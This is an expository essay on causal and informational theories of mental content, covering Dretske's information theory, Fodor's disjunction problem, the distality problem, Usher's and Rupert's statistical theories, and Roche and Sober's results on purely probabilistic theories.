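# Causal covariation and asymmetric-dependence theories of mental content

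## What a causal theory of mental content has to explain

Causal theories of mental content are meant to explain how a thought can be about something. When a person sees a dog and thinks that a dog is present, a certain group of neurons might fire. This firing differs little, electrically and chemically, from the firing of a neighbouring group, yet it is about dogs, while the other may be about sheep or about nothing. The simplest causal explanation for the difference is that dogs cause the first firing. Light from the dog enters the eye, signals travel inwards, and the neurons fire.

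Hardly anyone defends that answer as it stands. The American philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, who worked out the best-known causal theories in the 1980s, kept its central idea and tried to say which of a brain state's many causes determine its content. Wittgenstein had already asked what makes his image of a man an image of that man. According to *How To Get About* (2024), the issue goes back to Plato's *Cratylus*, and philosophers have failed ever since to adequately understand what representation is.

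### Symbols and their contents

The *content* of a mental state is what it represents, for example that a dog is present. A *mental symbol* is the physical state in the brain that has this content. Philosophers usually write the symbol in quotation marks, so "X" is a pattern of firing in somebody's brain and an X is the thing represented, such as a dog in the street. A neuroscientist with good enough instruments could record every occurrence of "X" and still not know its content.

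Fodor held that mental symbols combine much as words do. On his view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes it, they have a syntax, and the meaning of a complex symbol depends on the meanings of its parts. This is the hypothesis of a *language of thought*. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, notes that under this hypothesis we only need to explain what the simplest symbols mean. Once we explain how one symbol comes to mean dog and another brown, the rules of combination give us the meaning of a symbol for brown dog. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, pointed out that anyone who thinks people have beliefs and desires needs some account of how those states represent, even if they reject the language of thought.

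### Natural and derived meaning

English speakers use the verb "mean" for two different relations, and Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, gave the standard way of telling them apart. Someone who says "Those spots mean measles" cannot sensibly add that the patient did not have measles, because in that case the spots never meant measles. But someone who says "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" can add that the bus is half empty and the conductor has made a mistake, because the rings still meant that the bus was full. Grice called the first relation *natural* meaning and the second *nonnatural* meaning. Natural meaning is also called *indication*, and by definition it cannot be false.

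A person can mistake a fox for a dog and think that a dog is there. The thought is still about a dog, even though it is wrong. This is called *misrepresentation*, in which a mental symbol occurs when what it stands for is absent. A causal theorist has to explain how states that can be false arise from relations like that between smoke and fire, where falsehood is impossible. Most of the difficulties in the subject come from trying to explain this.

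Grice's own account of nonnatural meaning does not explain mental content. He proposed, roughly, that a speaker means something by an utterance when he intends it to produce a belief, or some other effect, in an audience by getting them to recognise that intention. An intention is itself a mental state with a content, so the account explains the meaning of words by presupposing the content of minds. Grice also criticised causal accounts of what signs mean. Men who think they are going to a dance tend to put on a tail coat, and people who see a man put one on tend to conclude that he is going to a dance, but the coat does not mean, in the way a sentence does, that he is going. Grice was discussing communication, so his objection may not apply to a causal theory of thought. But the example shows that a regular causal connection, even one that people have learned, can fall well short of nonnatural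 meaning.

Most causal theorists follow the order of explanation that Grice's account suggests, explaining the meaning of thoughts first and then the meaning of words. The sign "%" means percent because people have agreed to use it that way, and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* notes, a painting seems to have a subject only because its painter intended one. Signs and paintings therefore have *derived* meaning. Thoughts seem to have *underived* meaning, since a person can think about percentages before anyone settles on a sign for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists further reasons for this order: thinking animals appear to have evolved before systems of communication did, infants seem to represent things before they can speak, and some animals that think live largely alone. Some recent work on animal signals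 departs from this order by applying the same causal analysis directly to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, without first asking what the caller has in mind.

### Explaining content without using it

It would be no advance to say that a thought means that Colleen has measles because it is about Colleen's having measles. Fodor turned the ban on such circles into a schema. A theory has to supply a condition C such that

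"R represents S" is true if and only if C,

where the wording of C contains no term for meaning, truth, belief, intention or anything else of that family. Philosophers call this the *naturalistic requirement*. Fodor admitted that nobody has a general test for which words are off limits, and left the matter to intuition. He also put aside a second worry, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants exactly one label for each symbol: a condition could respect the ban and still allow several answers to the question of what R represents.

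In 1987 Fodor argued that content needs a naturalistic explanation because when physicists finish their list of the basic properties of things, charge will be on it and aboutness will not, so "if aboutness is real, it must be really something else." Boghossian quotes this passage in *Naturalizing Content* and replies that it begs the question, because Fodor gives no reason why a property should be real only if physics underwrites it. But Boghossian grants that people who believe that physical facts settle the mental ones owe an explanation. It is baffling how an arrangement of molecules could guarantee that someone believes Lully was a better composer than Purcell, and a naturalistic theory of meaning would make this less mysterious.

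Cummins objects that the ban is too easy to obey. A theorist can point to one occasion on which a cat produced the right symbol and say that the symbol means cat because of whatever mechanism was at work there. This account uses no forbidden words, but Cummins compares it to defining caloric, the imaginary fluid of early theories of heat, as the stuff that increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. That definition identifies caloric without explaining anything about it. The objection seems right, so condition C should avoid the notion of meaning and also make clear why a state that satisfies C should mean anything.

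### Why resemblance did not work

Before causal theories, philosophers usually thought resemblance was the natural relation that ties a thought to its object. Locke and Hume took ideas to be images, which refer to objects by resembling them. Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation", which did much to start the present debate, contains the best-known argument against this view. If Judy and Trudy are identical twins, a photograph of Judy resembles both equally but is only of Judy. A bad photograph may hardly look like Judy and still be of her. Whose picture it is seems to depend on who stood in front of the camera and so helped, in the right way, to produce it.

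There are other objections to explaining representation by resemblance. Fodor notes that resemblance is symmetric, so if a symbol resembles a dog, the dog also resembles the symbol, but dogs do not represent symbols. A picture can also fit several contents at once. Wittgenstein observed that a drawing of a man walking up a hill equally resembles a man walking backwards down it, but a thought of one is not a thought of the other.

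Causation does better than resemblance on these counts. It has a direction. It also holds between particular things, so if one tiger made the prints, another did not, however alike the two are. And it is part of the natural order if anything is. These points persuaded most philosophers in the field, but O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, argues that resemblance should be revived because nothing else explains why the content of a thought makes a difference to what people do.

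### The simplest theory and four kinds of wrong cause

In Boghossian's formula for the simplest theory, a symbol expresses a property P if it is a law that Ps cause occurrences of the symbol. Fodor called an early version the "crude causal theory". One can treat the formula as a procedure that takes a causal model of a brain and its surroundings, with arrows showing which variables affect which, and returns a label for each variable inside the brain. The label for "X" lists everything in the model that can cause "X". More refined theories prune this list in different ways. The pruning is meant to leave only the *content-fixing cause*, the one that settles what the symbol means.

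The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four kinds of cause that a causal theory must exclude from the content of a symbol that should mean dog. The original papers do not present these cases as neatly, but together they make a convenient test.

*Look-alikes* are the most familiar. A fox at dusk, far off or half behind a hedge, can cause "X", and so can a wolf or a stuffed or papier-mâché dog.

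*Direct intervention on the brain* might also fire the same neurons with no animal nearby. The cause could be a dose of LSD, a tumour, a well-placed electrode or a blow to the head.

A question can also cause a mental symbol to occur. Suppose "X" is a hearer's symbol for dogs, and it occurs in her when someone asks, "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" The words caused her to think of dogs, though she has made no mistake and her brain is working normally.

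Even in the best case, a dog causes "X" through *intermediate links* such as reflected light, an image on the retina and activity in the optic nerve. Each of these also causes "X", and more directly than the dog does. A causal theory therefore has to explain why "X" means dog and not retinal image of a dog, which is called the *distality problem*. Unlike foxes, which turn up only on some occasions and could be excluded from the sample, a retinal image is present whenever someone sees a dog.

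The look-alikes lead to the best-known difficulty in the field, the *disjunction problem*, which Fodor gave its usual form in 1984. Suppose that "X" occurs a thousand times in a year, and that dogs cause 980 of these occurrences and foxes cause the other 20. The natural verdict, that the person was right 980 times and wrong 20 times, assumes that "X" means dog, which is what the theory was meant to establish. The simplest causal theory counts both causes as part of the meaning, so "X" means dog-or-fox and the person was right every time. Fodor stressed that "X" correlates more closely with dog-or-fox than with either animal alone. A theorist who ties content to correlation therefore has a reason to prefer the disjunctive meaning. If whatever causes a symbol is part of what it means, then no occurrence of any symbol is ever false, and misrepresentation is impossible.

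Cummins has two replies to the suggestion that foxes cause "X" too unreliably to count toward its content. First, the connection becomes reliable if we describe the circumstances in enough detail, down to the particular fox, light and hedge. Second, some mistakes are perfectly regular, as when a person takes every shrew for a mouse.

The problem can arise without error. Boghossian observes that a thought about platypuses may prompt a thought about cows, and on the simplest theory the symbol in the second thought then has the content cow-or-platypus-thought. The question about Fido raises the same problem for thoughts about dogs. A remedy that screens out every mistake could therefore still leave a theory assigning the wrong content.

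Stampe's own remedy was to count only what happens under normal conditions, just as twelve rings in a stump mean twelve years only if the weather was normal. This plausibly rules out LSD, electrodes and foxes at dusk. It does not rule out retinal images, which are present even in the best light, or questions, which people ask under normal conditions. Fodor found a gap even in the fox case, where the remedy looks strongest. If "X" means dog in good light, it does not follow that "X" still means dog in bad light, and unless it does, the person who sees a fox at dusk has made no mistake. Dretske appealed instead to the information a symbol carries and later to its function, while Fodor appealed to the way some causes depend on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no way of separating the right causes from the wrong ones has general agreement, and critics usually suspect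 that a proposal tacitly reintroduces the notion of meaning.

The question also matters in practice. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Suppose neuroscientists could infer such a rule from a person's brain. They would have a formula over internal variables, perhaps with a large positive weight on v1 and a small negative one on v2, but they could not tell from the formula what v1 stands for, so someone would have to label it. Suppose v1 is high when the person's children are safe, but also when they only look safe, when a friend says on the telephone that they are, and when an electrode stimulates the right spot. A helper who labelled v1 with all of its causes could raise the number just as well by forging a telephone call as by protecting the children. Any proposal for labelling such variables by covariation,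 the regular relation between a symbol and a condition in the world, therefore has to rule out the same four kinds of wrong cause.

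## What it is for a brain state to carry information

Under the simplest causal theory, everything that can cause a mental symbol belongs to its content. Dretske replaced causation with a stricter relation in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), where the information a signal carries is whatever its occurrence guarantees about the world. A fuel gauge, a footprint and a firing neuron can all carry information in this way, whether or not anybody reads them. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), Dretske wrote that information existed before people did and that minds were made out of it.

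### Dretske's definition

Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure how much information a channel can transmit. When a fair die shows a three, six equally likely possibilities are reduced to one, so the throw generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. Engineers mostly want averages over all the signals a channel might carry. But averages cannot explain content, because the news that one's grandmother has had a stroke and the news that one's daughter is getting married have no average. Dretske therefore applied the theory's conditional probabilities to single signals.

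On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1.

P(A | B) is the probability of A given B, and k is what the receiver already knows. Let s be a petrol tank and r a reading on its gauge. The reading carries the information that there is petrol left if it is certain, given that reading, that there is petrol left. The second clause excludes anything that was already certain before the signal arrived.

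These probabilities must come from laws, not coincidence. If A happens to dial B's number whenever C dials D's, the ringing of D's telephone still carries no information about what A is doing. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in, because it would not read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F, but it carries none about the neighbour's room, even if that room is equally warm. A procedure for labelling brain states therefore needs a causal model as input, because a record of what has occurred together would not distinguish lawful connections from coincidences.

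We can test this definition and its successors on an example. Suppose a dog is present in 10% of the moments of a person's life, a fox in dim light in 2% and a fox in good light in 3%, and there is never more than one animal at a time. The symbol "X" occurs for every dog and every dim-light fox, and for nothing else. It therefore occurs in 12% of moments, and P(dog | "X") is 10/12, or about 0.83. Because this is less than 1, "X" does not carry the information that a dog is present. The probability that a dog or a dim-light fox is present is 0.12 before conditioning on "X" and 1 afterward, so "X" does carry the information that one or the other is present.

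Measuring information in bits gives the same result. Dretske also required a signal to carry as much information about s as s's being F generates. The presence of a dog generates log₂(1/0.10), or 3.32 bits. "X" raises the probability of a dog from 0.10 to 0.83, which amounts to only 3.06 bits, 0.26 fewer than required. The presence of a dog or a dim-light fox generates 3.06 bits, and "X" carries all of them.

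### Why the probability has to be 1

A threshold of 0.9 would be easier to meet, but Dretske gave three reasons against it. One is that a signal could carry the information that an animal is a dog and the information that it is brown without carrying the information that it is a brown dog. If the signal makes each of the two 0.91 likely, the probability of both together can be as low as 0.82.

His best-known reason rests on what he called the *xerox principle*, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Likewise, a perfect copy of a perfect copy still matches the original. Without this principle, he thought, information could not flow. If the required probability were only 0.9, every link in a chain could meet it while the whole chain fell short. When each stage depends only on the one before, two links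 at 0.91 can leave the probability at the far end at 0.83, and five links can leave it at 0.62. A symbol deep in the brain is at the end of a long chain of this kind.

Dretske also saw no principled way to set a probability threshold below 1. He wanted information to be good enough for knowledge, and someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

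The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought this was a mistake, because both ordinary people and scientists use the word "information" far more loosely (*Probability and information*). A lawyer's office that knows only the lawyer's travel plans still has information about where he is. A real particle counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms, but it would be absurd to call an experiment that uses one uninformative. Physicists have reported standard errors with their measurements since about the mid-nineteenth century. Suppes accepted that information decays along chains, since that is what happens when people copy things.

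Suppes seems right about the ordinary notion of information, but lowering the threshold would not be enough to make "X" mean *dog*. At a threshold of 0.8, "X" carries the information that a dog is present, but it also carries, with certainty, the information that a dog or a dim-light fox is present. A theorist would need a reason to choose the less probable of the two as the content.

### Background knowledge and channel conditions

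The letter k stands for what the receiver already knows, which is included because the same signal can carry more information for one receiver than for another. Suppose a chess player learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that it must be on either that square or one other, the signal also carries the information that it is on the other square. One objection is that a naturalistic theory may not take knowledge for granted. Dretske replied that one can apply the definition again to the signals that supplied the knowledge, and keep doing so until k is empty.

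In the example, the information that "X" carries depends on k, what the person already knows. If the person knows that the light is good, dim-light foxes are ruled out, P(dog | "X", good light) is 1, and "X" carries the information that a dog is present. In someone who doesn't know about the light, the same firing carries only the information that either a dog or a dim-light fox is present. This dependence on k is reasonable for gauges and their readers, but less so for a symbol that should mean dog whatever the person knows about the light.

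Dretske also needed an answer to the sceptic who thinks that no probability ever reaches 1. A voltmeter's spring might weaken, the resistance of its leads might change, or a prankster might interfere. If we count all these possibilities, the pointer never carries information about the voltage. Dretske treated certain *channel conditions* as fixed and considered how other things vary against that background. He compared this to calling a refrigerator empty, which would never be true if molecules counted as things. In the same way, he set the probability that a normal adult is hallucinating an entire football game at zero. He also ignored the possibility of interference from electrodes or LSD, at least for people who never encounter them.

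Dretske's treatment of a similar case tells against removing the foxes in the same way, by making good light a channel condition. If the boy coming through the door could be either Jimmy or his twin Johnny, a person who sees him does not get the information that it is Jimmy, however rarely Johnny comes home at that hour. Dim-light foxes turn up in one moment out of fifty, so they too are a real possibility. Dretske admitted that deciding what counts as fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, and argued that our concept of knowledge has the same feature. This is more awkward for a theory of content, because whoever decides whether the light is fixed or variable thereby decides whether "X" carries dog or dog-or-dim-light-fox.

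### Choosing among nested contents

Even with the channel settled, every signal carries many pieces of information. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is not a circle, and that it is a square or a circle. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then by the xerox principle the sound carries that information too. Dretske called these further pieces of information *nested* in the first.

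To give each symbol a single content, Dretske distinguished two ways of carrying information. A signal carries the information that s is F in *digital* form if it carries no further information about s beyond what is nested in s's being F. Otherwise it carries this information in *analog* form. A photograph of an apple carries the information that this is an apple in analog form, because it also carries information about the apple's colour, its size and the orange beside it. The statement "this is an apple" omits those details and carries the information in digital form. On Dretske's view, seeing is like the photograph in this respect, while believing is like the statement. Recognising or classifying something therefore involves extracting one piece of information and discarding the rest. Someone who glances round a well-lit room may see 28 people without believing that there are 28, because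 she never extracted the number from her experience.

The digital content of a symbol is the most specific piece of information that it carries. For "X" the candidates include animal, dog-or-fox and dog-or-dim-light-fox, and the last is the most specific, since the others follow from it. "X" therefore has a single content, but that content is dog-or-dim-light-fox rather than dog. This also makes error impossible, because "X" never occurs without a dog or a dim-light fox. Dretske accepted that information cannot be false, and compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a duck. He instead explained error by arguing that a symbol acquires, through learning, the function of carrying a certain piece of information, and sometimes fails to perform it.

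Specificity also does not draw some finer distinctions. If a law guarantees that whatever is F is also G, then any signal that carries the information that something is F also carries the information that it is G. Water always contains oxygen, so any signal that carries the information that there is water in the glass also carries the information that there are oxygen atoms in it. The rule gives the right answer here, because water is the more specific of the two. But if a law tied two properties together in both directions, neither would be more specific, so the rule could not choose between them, even though a person can believe that something has one without believing that it has the other.

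### Mutual information and Usher's theory

Later theorists dropped the requirement of certainty and instead compared the conditions a symbol might stand for. On their view, the symbol means whichever condition it is most strongly tied to, so no threshold is needed. What the symbol means then depends on how one measures the strength of the tie.

Two of the possible measures run in opposite directions. P(dog | "X") measures how safely one can infer a dog from the symbol, and P("X" | dog) measures how reliably a dog produces it. *Mutual information* combines both by comparing how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, point out that philosophers use this term for two different quantities. Some mean the figure for a single pair of events,

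log₂ [P(dog | "X") / P(dog)],

which is the 3.06 bits calculated above. In information theory the term means an average of such figures over all four combinations of symbol or no symbol with dog or no dog, each weighted by how often it occurs. The combination of "X" and a dog contributes 0.306 bits to the average, "X" without a dog takes away 0.049, neither contributes 0.134, and a dog without "X" never happens. The total is 0.39 bits.

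| Candidate label | P(label given "X") | P("X" given label) | Single-pair figure (bits) | Average mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.83 | 1.00 | 3.06 | 0.39 |
| fox | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.74 | 0.02 |
| dim-light fox | 0.17 | 1.00 | 3.06 | 0.06 |
| dog or fox | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 0.42 |
| dog or dim-light fox | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.06 | 0.53 |

Dog-or-dim-light-fox scores highest on the averaged measure, with 0.53 bits, which is all the information that "X" contains. No condition can share more than that with "X", and a condition that holds exactly when "X" occurs always shares that much. Even dog-or-fox, which includes all the foxes that the person recognises correctly, scores higher than dog. So a theorist who adopts average mutual information as the rule for content faces the disjunction problem again.

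In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), the psychologist Marius Usher based a theory of content on mutual information. Usher proposed that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, even if something else caused it on a particular occasion. This makes misrepresentation possible, because a fox can cause "X" even though "X" represents dogs, the more likely cause. According to Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* (2020), one of Usher's two conditions is that the symbol carries more information about the thing it represents than about anything else. The philosopher Chris Eliasmith defended a similar theory, in which statistical dependence counts in both directions. Roche and Sober interpret both theories as using the mutual information between a single pair of states.

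If the only candidates are dogs and foxes, this rule gives the right label, since dog scores 3.06 bits and fox 1.74. It also works when one candidate is much more common than the other. Suppose the person moves somewhere with few dogs and many foxes, so that a dog is present in 1% of moments, a dim-light fox in 8% and a good-light fox in 12%. Foxes now cause 89% of the occurrences of "X". But a dog still produces "X" every time and a fox only two times in five, so dog keeps the higher score. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argued that statistical relations of this kind could replace the functions that other theorists had invoked. Usher was arguing against Dan Ryder's theory, in which cells in the cortex come to detect the sources of correlated properties.

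If dim-light foxes are also a candidate, the rule cannot single out dogs, because dog, dim-light fox and the disjunction of the two tie at 3.06 bits. If one dog in twenty fails to cause "X", as might happen with a real symbol, dim-light foxes score higher than dogs, and the rule implies that "X" means dim-light fox. Anyone can construct such a rival by describing in detail the circumstances in which foxes do cause "X", as Cummins does. The theory therefore needs a list of admissible classes in addition to the probabilities.

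### Rupert's best test theory

The philosopher Robert Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, supplies a list that admits only *natural kinds*, the groupings that the natural sciences find useful, such as gold or bacteria. The *extension* of a symbol is the set of things to which it applies. For a basic symbol for a natural kind, Rupert holds that this set consists of the members of whichever kind is most efficient at causing the symbol. He measures efficiency by a *success rate*, the number of times that members of the kind have caused this symbol divided by the number of times they have caused any symbol.

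The success rate differs from the share of a symbol's occurrences that a kind causes. Horses may cause only 5% of a person's thoughts about horses, because most of those thoughts come from conversation or from other thoughts. But of the horses that make her think of anything, perhaps 99% make her think of a horse. Boghossian's example, in which a thought about platypuses prompts a thought about cows, therefore does little harm to this theory unless thoughts about platypuses prompt thoughts about cows more reliably than cows do.

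The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with a record of one creature's encounters with three kinds of thing. For one of its symbols, "X1", the record comes to this:

| Kind | Encounters | Encounters that caused "X1" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| K2 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| K3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

K1 is the most frequent cause of "X1", but "X1" means K2 because K2 causes "X1" every time K2 occurs. The record contains only what has happened to this creature, so an electrode that would reliably cause "X1" doesn't affect what "X1" means if nobody ever inserts it.

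In the example, dogs have a success rate of 1.0 and foxes 0.4, so "X" means dog. This assumes that foxes in good light cause some other symbol, such as one for foxes. Rupert excludes encounters that cause no symbol. If the person failed to notice foxes in good light, only the dim-light encounters would count, and foxes' success rate would rise to 1.0. Rupert allows a symbol to have a disjunctive extension when two kinds tie well ahead of the rest, as jadeite and nephrite might for a symbol for jade. "X" would then apply to both dogs and foxes, although it would occur on the same occasions as before. So what "X" means depends partly on when the person's other symbols occur.

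Dim-light foxes and the disjunction also have success rates of 1.0, and only the restriction to natural kinds excludes them. Rupert concedes that his theory could not solve the disjunction problem without this restriction. His main defence is that a naturalist wants to connect mental symbols with the kinds that the sciences recognise, and no science recognises a kind made up of horses and cows on dark nights. A purely physical description can pick out the class of all solid objects that have ever shattered a windscreen, but that does not make the class a natural kind. He adds that psychologists have more success when they assume that symbols refer to uniform kinds.

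Rupert considers an objection to this last argument. If better psychology is a good enough reason to discard disjunctions, we could use the same reason to declare that "horse" means horse and "cow" means cow, and dispense with the theory. He replies that the restriction is a single choice of framework, while a list of separate declarations would not explain what the correct labels have in common. That seems a fair reply, but the restriction leaves the rule with no label for symbols of chairs, debts or the safety of one's children, since these are not natural kinds. Rupert expects the rule to apply mainly to a few very general symbols that infants acquire early, perhaps one for physical objects. People's intentions would then help determine what later symbols mean. For instance, if a person's "dog" symbol responded well to some breeds and poorly to others, Rupert's basic rule would assign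 it only the first group, so he relies on her intention to name a single kind that includes all the breeds.

Any rule that relies on one direction of dependence also faces a worry from biology. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that the direction an animal needs depends on how much its mistakes harm it. When food is scarce and a wasted chase does little harm, a predator does best with a symbol that occurs for all its prey, even if there are many false alarms. If larger predators cause some of those false alarms, it needs a symbol that occurs only for prey. Rupert's rule depends only on how reliably things produce the symbol. Rupert replies that Godfrey-Smith's argument assumes an animal that acts automatically on each symbol, while people usually deliberate first. This reply defends the theory for adults, but less clearly for the infants to whom the rule is meant to apply.

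The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Rupert's theory on a small child who often hears the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" and seldom meets a pig. The theory compares success rates, so how often she hears the question does not matter in itself, but practice can make it a more reliable cause of her thinking of a pig than pigs are. Suppose she has heard it fifty times and thought of a pig on 48 of them, but took two of the five real pigs she has noticed for dogs. The question then has a success rate of 0.96 and pigs have one of 0.6, so the theory implies that her symbol for pigs means the question. The encyclopedia assumes that questions form a linguistic natural kind. A defender of the theory could deny this, because Rupert counts only the kinds of sciences that do not deal in meaning, and what makes something a question seems to be what it means. This defence again relies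 on the list of admissible kinds, because on success rates alone her symbol would still mean the question.

### What probabilities alone can achieve

These theories use different measures but share a common form, which Roche and Sober examine in general. They define a *purely probabilistic causal theory* as one that determines a symbol's content using only a set of candidate contents, all of them possible causes of the symbol, and a probability distribution. They consider eight such theories, two of which are equivalent, and apply two very easy tests to each.

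In the disjunction problem, the candidate contents are X, Y and X-or-Y, where X and Y exclude each other and the symbol sometimes occurs with each. In the distality problem, they are three successive links in a causal chain, and X, the right answer, is the middle link. A theory passes a test if it selects X alone on at least one probability distribution. Roche and Sober call passing both tests the *hard problem*.

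| Rule for the content | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| P(content given symbol) = 1 | fails | fails |
| P(symbol given content) = 1 | passes | fails |
| symbol and content raise each other's probability | passes | fails |
| highest P(content given symbol) | fails | passes |
| highest P(symbol given content) | passes | fails |
| symbol raises the content's probability the most | passes | fails |
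| content raises the symbol's probability the most | passes | fails |

A rule that picks the most probable content given the symbol fails because it favours disjunctions, which are at least as probable as either of their parts. Rules that pick the condition that most reliably produces the symbol fail because they favour the last link in the causal chain. Suppose that dogs affect "X" only through a certain retinal pattern, and that the pattern makes "X" more likely. Then P("X" | dog) is a weighted average of the probability of "X" with the pattern and its lower probability without it. The pattern therefore produces "X" more reliably than dogs do, unless dogs always produce the pattern.

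Roche and Sober also combined two or more of the rules with "and" or "or", and proved that none of the 240 resulting theories passes both tests. They then tried a rule based on average mutual information. It first selects the set of alternatives that shares the most information with the symbol, then the member of that set with the highest single-pair figure. This rule passes the disjunction test but fails the distality test.

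They also correct Fodor's argument from correlation, which holds if a close correlation means a high probability given "X". Statisticians use "correlation" for a coefficient that runs from −1 to 1 and takes account of how common each thing is. In the example, this coefficient is 0.90 for dog and 0.88 for dog-or-fox, so "X" correlates more closely with dog. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) note in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that if a belief's content is whatever it correlates with positively, the belief can obviously be false. But the coefficient for dog-or-dim-light-fox is exactly 1, which is higher than the coefficient for dog.

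As that figure suggests, a theory can pass the disjunction test and still go wrong on an ordinary case. In the distribution Roche and Sober use to show that a theory can pass, the symbol occurs for every X and for only 15% of Ys, while Ys are very common. Its occurrence raises the probability of X from 0.18 to 0.39 and lowers that of X-or-Y from 0.82 to 0.61, so the disjunction is excluded. Dim-light foxes are much harder to exclude because they always cause "X". With dog, dim-light fox and their disjunction as candidates, none of the eight theories selects dog alone. Dog meets the conditions of only two rules, the one that requires P(symbol given content) to be 1 and the one that requires symbol and content to raise each other's probability. The disjunction also meets both, so none of the 240 combinations can separate it from dog either. Roche and Sober acknowledge that their tests are weak,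 and describe failing one as a death blow and passing one as a minor victory.

They found one formula that passes both tests. It squares each content's probability given the symbol, subtracts the square of its prior probability, and selects the content with the largest result. They do not recommend it, because there is no evident reason to square the probabilities rather than cube them. It also fails a stricter version of the disjunction test, in which X and Y each make the symbol more likely. A dog and a fox in dim light both do this, and the formula gives dog 0.68 and the disjunction 0.99, so it selects the disjunction.

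Roche and Sober still think the approach deserves patience as a research programme. Their companion paper, *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, considers how an observer should choose between a hypothesis on which some of an organism's beliefs are false and one on which all are true. It uses the Akaike criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable parameter. The criterion may help us choose a label, but it does not explain what makes that label correct. Roche and Sober's negative results are also a reason to consider theories that use something besides probabilities, such as Rupert's list of natural kinds or Dretske's functions.

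## How an indicator acquires a function

"X" indicates dogs only if it never occurs without a dog, so indication alone doesn't allow for error. To allow for it, a theorist has to say which occurrences of "X" fix its content, so that others can have the same content and be false. Fodor calls the false ones *wild*. Stampe tried to separate the two kinds by the conditions in which they occur, and Dretske at first by when they occur. Most later theorists have relied on what the symbol is for.

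### Normal conditions

Stampe counted only the causes that operate in normal conditions. Suppose these include good light and a clear view, and that in such conditions only a dog causes "X". The light is then as necessary for "X" as the dog is. Causation alone gives no reason to treat the dog as the content and the light as background, so "X" might as well mean *dog-in-good-light*. But then a person who correctly spotted a dog at dusk would be thinking, falsely, that a well-lit dog was there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the objection that "X" might include the light in its content to Fodor's 1984 paper.

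What an instrument represents is easy to distinguish from background conditions. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, but people read it as the temperature because a thermometer is for measuring temperature. Fodor contrasts instruments with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies slightly with his body temperature and the air temperature. If either temperature stays fixed, the diameter tracks the other. The coin is not there to measure anything, so nothing makes one temperature what the coin represents and the other a background condition.

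He makes a similar point about Stampe's tree rings. Suppose insects bore rings into a trunk that look like annual growth rings. Stampe's account has to treat these as false readings of the tree's age. But they may not be readings at all, just as wind marks in sand are not a sentence, even if they look like one. If trees grew rings to keep a calendar, we could distinguish a correct ring, a faulty ring and a mark that only resembles a ring. Since they don't, we have no basis for calling the insects' rings false.

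Appealing to normal conditions seems to help only where something has a purpose. A thermometer gets its purpose from its makers' intentions, which a naturalistic theory may not use. Hearts and eyes seem to have purposes that nobody intended, and in 1984 Fodor thought a theory of content should rely on natural purposes of this kind, though he later became one of the best-known critics of that approach. If a belief's content is whatever causes it when the mind's mechanisms are working as they should, then every belief formed in those circumstances is true. Fodor noticed this drawback and was willing to accept it. But people with healthy eyes and brains do mistake foxes for dogs at dusk, so anyone who follows him has to explain why dusk isn't among the proper circumstances.

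### The learning period

In 1981 Dretske distinguished a symbol's occurrences during learning from its occurrences afterwards. While a child is learning what dogs are, a teacher makes sure that she sees them clearly, and a symbol "X" develops as a response to the information that a dog is present. After that, poorer signals can trigger "X", and it keeps its content even when no dog is there. Dretske compares the symbol to a patch of blue ink on a map, which means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, even where a careless mapmaker has put it in the wrong place. Similarly, a child who has learned to recognise birds and says "bird" when an aeroplane passes has misrepresented the aeroplane as a bird.

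Fodor called Dretske's appeal to a learning period "ingenious but hopeless". People go on refining their use of a symbol for years, so there is no date on which learning stops and error becomes possible. The account also implies that innate symbols could never be false, since nobody was taught them. But his main objection would hold even if training ended at a definite moment. Suppose a girl sees only dogs while learning the symbol "X", and the day after training ends, a fox at dusk causes "X". Dretske wants to count this as an error. But the fox would also have caused "X" if she had seen it at dusk during training. The information a signal carries depends on what would cause it as well as on what does, so her training connected "X" with dog-or-fox, and her thought about the fox is true.

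Dretske could not easily reply that only the actual training matters. Fodor points out that Dretske had taken the opposite view about a planet that has both water and another liquid that people there cannot tell from it. Dretske held that if someone there learns the concept from samples of only one liquid, her belief about a sample is still that it is one liquid or the other, because the other would have produced the same response.

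A better reply is that the teacher would have corrected the girl if she had responded to a fox during training. Fodor thinks neither he nor Dretske could accept this reply, because the content of "X" would then depend on what the teacher meant to teach. The theory would explain the content of the girl's thoughts by presupposing the content of the teacher's. Treating the good light of the lessons as a channel condition would not help either, because the lessons could equally have taught her dog-in-good-light.

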